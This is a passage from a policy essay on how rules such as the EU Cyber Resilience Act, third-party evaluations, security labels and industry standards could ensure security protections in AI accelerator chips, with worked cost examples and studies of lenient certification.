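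These reports should give governments better data on real attacks, but they won't cover most of what is known about weaknesses in AI hardware. Vendors must report a flaw only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it. Researchers who break into their own GPU aren't malicious actors, so the vendor wouldn't have to report their attack. The reports also go to national response teams and ENISA, not to the public.

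A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities can also take its products off the market. If the vendor in the running example sold its 5 million chips at $30,000 each in one year, the largest possible fine would be $3.75 billion, while protecting every chip would cost $700 million. The vendor would have a financial reason to comply with a rule requiring the protection if it thought the chance of that fine was above about 19%.

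But a rule that covers only part of the world spreads the design cost over fewer chips. Suppose a tenth of the vendor's chips go to the EU, and the vendor builds the protection into those chips and sells it as an option elsewhere. Society would lose about $70 million. The rule would pay off if the vendor put the protection in all its chips, but at $100 per chip it would probably rather make two versions.

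### Who checks the chip

The Act sorts products into categories, and riskier ones need a stricter check.

| Category | Examples found in data centres | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Anything not listed below | The manufacturer assesses its own product |
| Important, class I | Microprocessors and application-specific chips with security functions; operating systems; network interfaces | Self-assessment if the manufacturer applies recognised standards; otherwise an independent body |
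| Important, class II | Tamper-resistant microprocessors; firewalls; hypervisors, which run virtual machines | An independent body |
| Critical | Secure elements; devices for secure cryptographic processing | A European certificate if the Commission requires one; otherwise as for class II |

The lists have no entry for GPUs or AI accelerators. A product counts as important only if its core function matches one of the categories; containing a listed component isn't enough. A vendor could argue that an accelerator's core function is arithmetic, even though it contains a security processor. If regulators agreed, the vendor could assess the whole accelerator itself, while the security processor that protects the keys might face a stricter check if a supplier sold it separately.

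Manufacturers also don't yet know exactly what they will have to do. In July, *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (cyberresilienceact.eu, 2026), a post on an independent guide, reported that no standard had yet received the official recognition manufacturers need to self-assess class I products. The Commission was also proposing to give the standards bodies two more months to finish their drafts. In August, the telecoms standards institute ETSI put forward 17 draft standards for products ranging from firewalls to toys, but *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026) lists none for processors. Unless another body's standard for processors gains recognition in time, makers of class I chips will have to go to an independent evaluator.

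### What the Act leaves out

The Act covers a product's own security, not the harm its owner does with it. Even a perfectly secure accelerator can be smuggled, or used to train a dangerous model in secret. The Act therefore creates no demand for location checks or reports on computing use, and a vendor couldn't expect the same work to meet both the European requirements and those of the Chip Security Act.

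It also largely leaves out cloud services, which come under a separate EU directive on network security. A chip that a cloud company designs for its own data centres and only rents out may never count as "made available on the market", since no customer receives it. Google and Amazon could then face lighter product rules for their own chips than Nvidia does for the chips it sells them. Accelerators put on sale before December 2027 are also exempt from the main duties, unless somebody substantially modifies them.

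Individual countries can't fill these gaps by adding their own security conditions for selling a product, at least on matters the Act covers, but they can set stricter conditions for what they buy themselves. A government that wanted tamper-evident accelerators could therefore demand them for its own data centres, though its buying power would be limited in the ways the Orange Book's sponsors discovered.

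### Evaluators whom the vendor pays

When a product needs an independent check, it matters a lot who chooses the evaluator. The Common Criteria, the international scheme that replaced the Orange Book, let the vendor choose and pay a licensed commercial laboratory. Anderson pointed out in 2001 that a vendor would look for the laboratory that asked the fewest questions and charged the least. About 30 countries accept each other's certificates up to a certain level, so a certificate from a lenient laboratory can be as useful commercially as one from a strict laboratory.

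Suppose both kinds of laboratory pass 95% of products with real protection, but the strict one passes 10% of imitations and the lenient one 70%. In the lemons example, where 60% of claims are true, buyers can pay about $140 for protection with a strict certificate but only about $101 with a lenient one, which barely covers an honest vendor's costs. If buyers can't tell the certificates apart, a vendor of imitations will always go to the lenient laboratory.

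The vendor also strongly influences what the evaluator checks, because it writes the security target, a document that lists the vendor's claims about the product and the conditions in which they hold. Windows 2000 received a certificate in 2002 on the assumption that its users were cooperative and that nobody would make a determined attack. At the lower and middle levels, evaluators spend much of their time examining design documents rather than trying to break the product.

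Hardware evaluations have missed serious weaknesses. In 2008 the Cambridge researchers Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson showed they could tap card details and PINs from two widely used British payment terminals with simple tools such as a bent paperclip. The banks' trade body had described the terminals as "evaluated" under the Common Criteria, although the official British scheme had never certified them. In 2024 the security firm NinjaLab described a flaw in Infineon security chips that about 80 evaluations at the highest levels had missed over 14 years. Exploiting it required physical access and specialist equipment, but the evaluations were supposed to consider such attacks. A root of trust in an accelerator does a similar job to these chips, so a certificate for one would be useful evidence of its quality but far from proof.

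Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers still choose their own evaluators, which is one of the main weaknesses of the Common Criteria. The Act limits shopping around by requiring manufacturers to declare that they haven't applied to another body at the same time, and requiring evaluators to tell each other about certificates they refuse or withdraw. But an evaluator can publish its report only if the manufacturer agrees, so a buyer may learn that a chip passed without learning how hard the evaluator tried to break it.

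### A seal on untrustworthy websites

The clearest measurement of what lenient certification can do comes from a study of websites. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examined about half a million popular sites, some of which displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe. Edelman judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a firm that ran automated tests for spam, spyware and other dangers.

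| Sites | Number | Share that were untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely than untrustworthy ones to have it. Here 0.38% of the untrustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.17% of the trustworthy ones, so a visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it less after seeing the seal.

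TRUSTe charged the companies it certified up to $7,999 a year and relied heavily on their descriptions of their own practices. It had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. None of the 3,416 complaints it received since January 2003 led it to require a change at any member site. Its early members were mostly reputable, which gave the seal a good reputation that less scrupulous sites could later exploit. By Edelman's measure, none of the sites certified in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of those certified in January 2006.

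TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to make changes first. Edelman also served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and he measured things that TRUSTe's rules didn't cover, such as how much email a site sent. Still, users probably took the seal as a sign of general good conduct. The difference remained when Edelman compared only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail the tests.

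BBBOnLine checked applicants more carefully, and only three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy. At the rate for other sites, there would have been about seven, so chance could explain the difference. The careful checks also made the process slow. Few sites took part, and BBBOnLine eventually closed the programme to new applicants. A strict certifier for AI hardware could face the same problem if vendors could choose another certifier or sell without a certificate. Edelman suggests making certifiers liable for careless decisions and publishing complaints about the products they approve, and either measure could work for chips too.

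### What labels achieve

Experiments suggest that people will pay for security when a label makes it visible. Shane Johnson and colleagues (2020) asked British consumers to choose between internet-connected devices with and without security labels. The labels affected their choices, and they were willing to pay as much for security as for extra functions. These choices were hypothetical, but Pardis Emami-Naeini and colleagues (2023) gave 180 participants a real incentive to state what they would pay. The participants still offered significantly more for devices with better security and privacy.

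Both studies showed the information directly to people who were buying for themselves. A company choosing accelerators compares many more features, and its purchasing staff may never see a label. Participants also wanted protection for their own data, and the experiments give no reason to expect that they would have paid for a label if the protection had gone to strangers.

Singapore has run a labelling scheme for connected consumer devices since 2020. It has four levels:

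1. The product meets basic requirements, such as no shared default password.
2. The developer also follows secure design practices.
3. An approved laboratory has also analysed the software.
4. The laboratory has also tried to break in.

Different levels let careful makers stand out, which a single pass mark can't do. Finland, Germany and South Korea recognise the labels, so a maker can use the same tests in several markets. The label is voluntary for most products, but Singapore made it compulsory for Wi-Fi routers. An attacker can use a hijacked router against other people without its owner noticing, so a voluntary label would give the maker little reason to prevent this.

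The United States has struggled to start a similar scheme. The Federal Communications Commission approved the voluntary Cyber Trust Mark for wireless consumer devices in March 2024 and chose the testing company UL Solutions to lead it. In 2025 the commission began to investigate the company's ties to China, and UL Solutions withdrew that December, before any product had carried the mark. Presidential orders had meanwhile called for federal agencies to buy only labelled consumer devices from January 2027, but manufacturers had no way to get the label.

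None of these schemes covers AI accelerators. A label might be more useful on rented computing, because a hospital or small laboratory can't inspect a cloud company's machines. For example, the label could state whether confidential computing is on by default and whether an independent team has tested the building's security against intruders.

### Standards that the industry writes

Large buyers have begun to arrange their own reviews. The Open Compute Project, in which cloud companies and their suppliers share designs for data-centre hardware, introduced a security review programme called SAFE in 2023. Before then, several cloud companies might each have demanded a separate audit of the same device. Under SAFE, a vendor hires one reviewer from an approved list to examine the device's firmware and sign a short public report.

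The reviewer's report identifies the exact firmware by its cryptographic fingerprint. A customer can compare this with the fingerprint in the device's attestation report to confirm that the machine is running the version the reviewer examined. Attestation alone can't show whether the firmware is good.

The vendor pays the reviewer under SAFE, as under the Common Criteria. But Google and Microsoft helped create SAFE, and they have the skill to notice a careless review and can buy from other vendors. That should discourage lenient reviews on matters that affect the cloud companies. Those companies have much less reason to insist on protections for outsiders. SAFE also concentrates on firmware, so a device can pass with a weakness in the silicon.

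Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, offers a theoretical reason for firms to set standards together. Competition for market share can eliminate the price premium that discourages sellers from cutting quality buyers cannot see. An industry association could preserve quality by setting standards and punishing members that break them. Kranton notes that European industries have traditionally regulated themselves this way, whereas in the United States such regulation is mostly reserved for the government. American chip companies that agreed to punish a rival over security could therefore face antitrust challenges.

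The draft standard for SL5, RAND's highest security level, extends industry cooperation to AI data centres. Security staff from leading laboratories contributed to it, so its requirements are more likely to be practical, and chip designers can see what these customers may want later in the decade. No law requires laboratories to adopt the standard, but governments could make parts of it a condition of contracts or licences, or insurers could require them, as often happens with voluntary standards.

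For now the draft is mainly a specification. An evaluator would also have to decide whether a data centre meets it, which would require testing the site against an attacker with the resources of a major state. Few private laboratories could do that without help from an intelligence agency.

### A fixed share for security

Hastings proposes a rule that would spare the regulator from choosing the protections. Under the scheme, called FAIRSHARE, vendors would have to spend a set share of their development costs on security, and each device would have to spend a set share of its processing time or energy on it:

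1. The regulator sets the shares for a sector, such as health care.
2. Each vendor chooses the protections and publishes how it uses the budget.
3. The device measures how much of its own effort goes into security and records this in a log.
4. The regulator tests products, fines vendors that fall short and rewards users who send in their logs, for instance with a tax credit.

Because FAIRSHARE would bind every vendor, none would lose customers by being the first to add a defence. Vendors know their own products best, and they could compete to offer the most protection within the same budget. A vendor that publicly claimed to block a certain kind of attack could also be easier to sue if the claim proved false.

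Hastings simulated contests between attackers and defenders with about 1.1 million combinations of settings. Defenders' total losses, including their security spending, were generally lowest when they spent 20% to 40% of their assets on security. This result is a poor basis for a rule on chips because it describes a share of everything the defenders own, not of a processor's time, and because the settings are guesses, as real data on attacks are scarce.

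An accelerator that gave up 20% of its processing time would do 80% of the work, so an operator would need 25% more chips. That would add $7,500 to the cost of each $30,000 accelerator, which is 50 times the harm to outsiders in the running example. Spending $140 per chip would cover giving up only about half a percent of its processing time. Hastings accepts that different sectors may need different shares, but to set them the regulator would need much the same information about harm as it would for an ordinary standard.

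A rule about effort can also discourage efficiency. If a vendor provided the same protection with a tenth of the processing time, it would have to use the time it saved on something else. A tamper-evident enclosure uses almost no processing time, so it would barely count towards the device's share. Vendors also choose the protections and would probably pick ones that customers appreciate, so FAIRSHARE would be unlikely to produce a location check.

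Measuring the effort is feasible on ordinary processors. Hastings trained a small neural network to estimate from 20 hardware counters how much a defence was slowing the machine, and it was accurate for the two defences tested. Accelerators would need a similar tool that works in confidential mode, where Nvidia disables detailed performance counters. The vendor would also train and supply the network used to assess its own compliance, so the regulator would have to check the network for bias.

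### Capture and delay

Firms that help to write a standard can shape it to suit themselves. Leland found that an industry that sets its own minimum quality standard will probably set it too high, because keeping out cheaper competitors raises prices. Large vendors can also spread the cost of compliance over more chips. A $10 million evaluation adds $2 per chip for a vendor that sells 5 million, but $500 per chip for a start-up that sells 20,000. Grants or a simpler procedure for small firms would reduce the gap, but a weak chip is as useful to a thief whether its vendor is small or large.

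If buyers oppose a feature, the greater risk is probably that the standard will be too low. The same industry could favour strict rules on confidential computing, where it has a product to sell, and weak rules against smuggling.

Standards also take a long time to write. The European Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in September 2022, and its main duties will apply more than five years later. Nvidia announced the H100 also in 2022 and has since introduced two newer generations of chips. A detailed list of required circuits written then would have been out of date before it took effect.

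The Act avoids some of this by requiring "state of the art" protection for data instead of naming particular methods. In late 2026 the US National Security Agency and eight large technology companies urged organisations to adopt encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Stanislavova notes that such warnings could change what counts as state of the art sooner than expected, without any new law. But a broad phrase gives vendors less certainty about what to build, and hardware can't always be updated when the standard changes. For example, a chip may have to be replaced if its identity key is burned into fuses for an older method.
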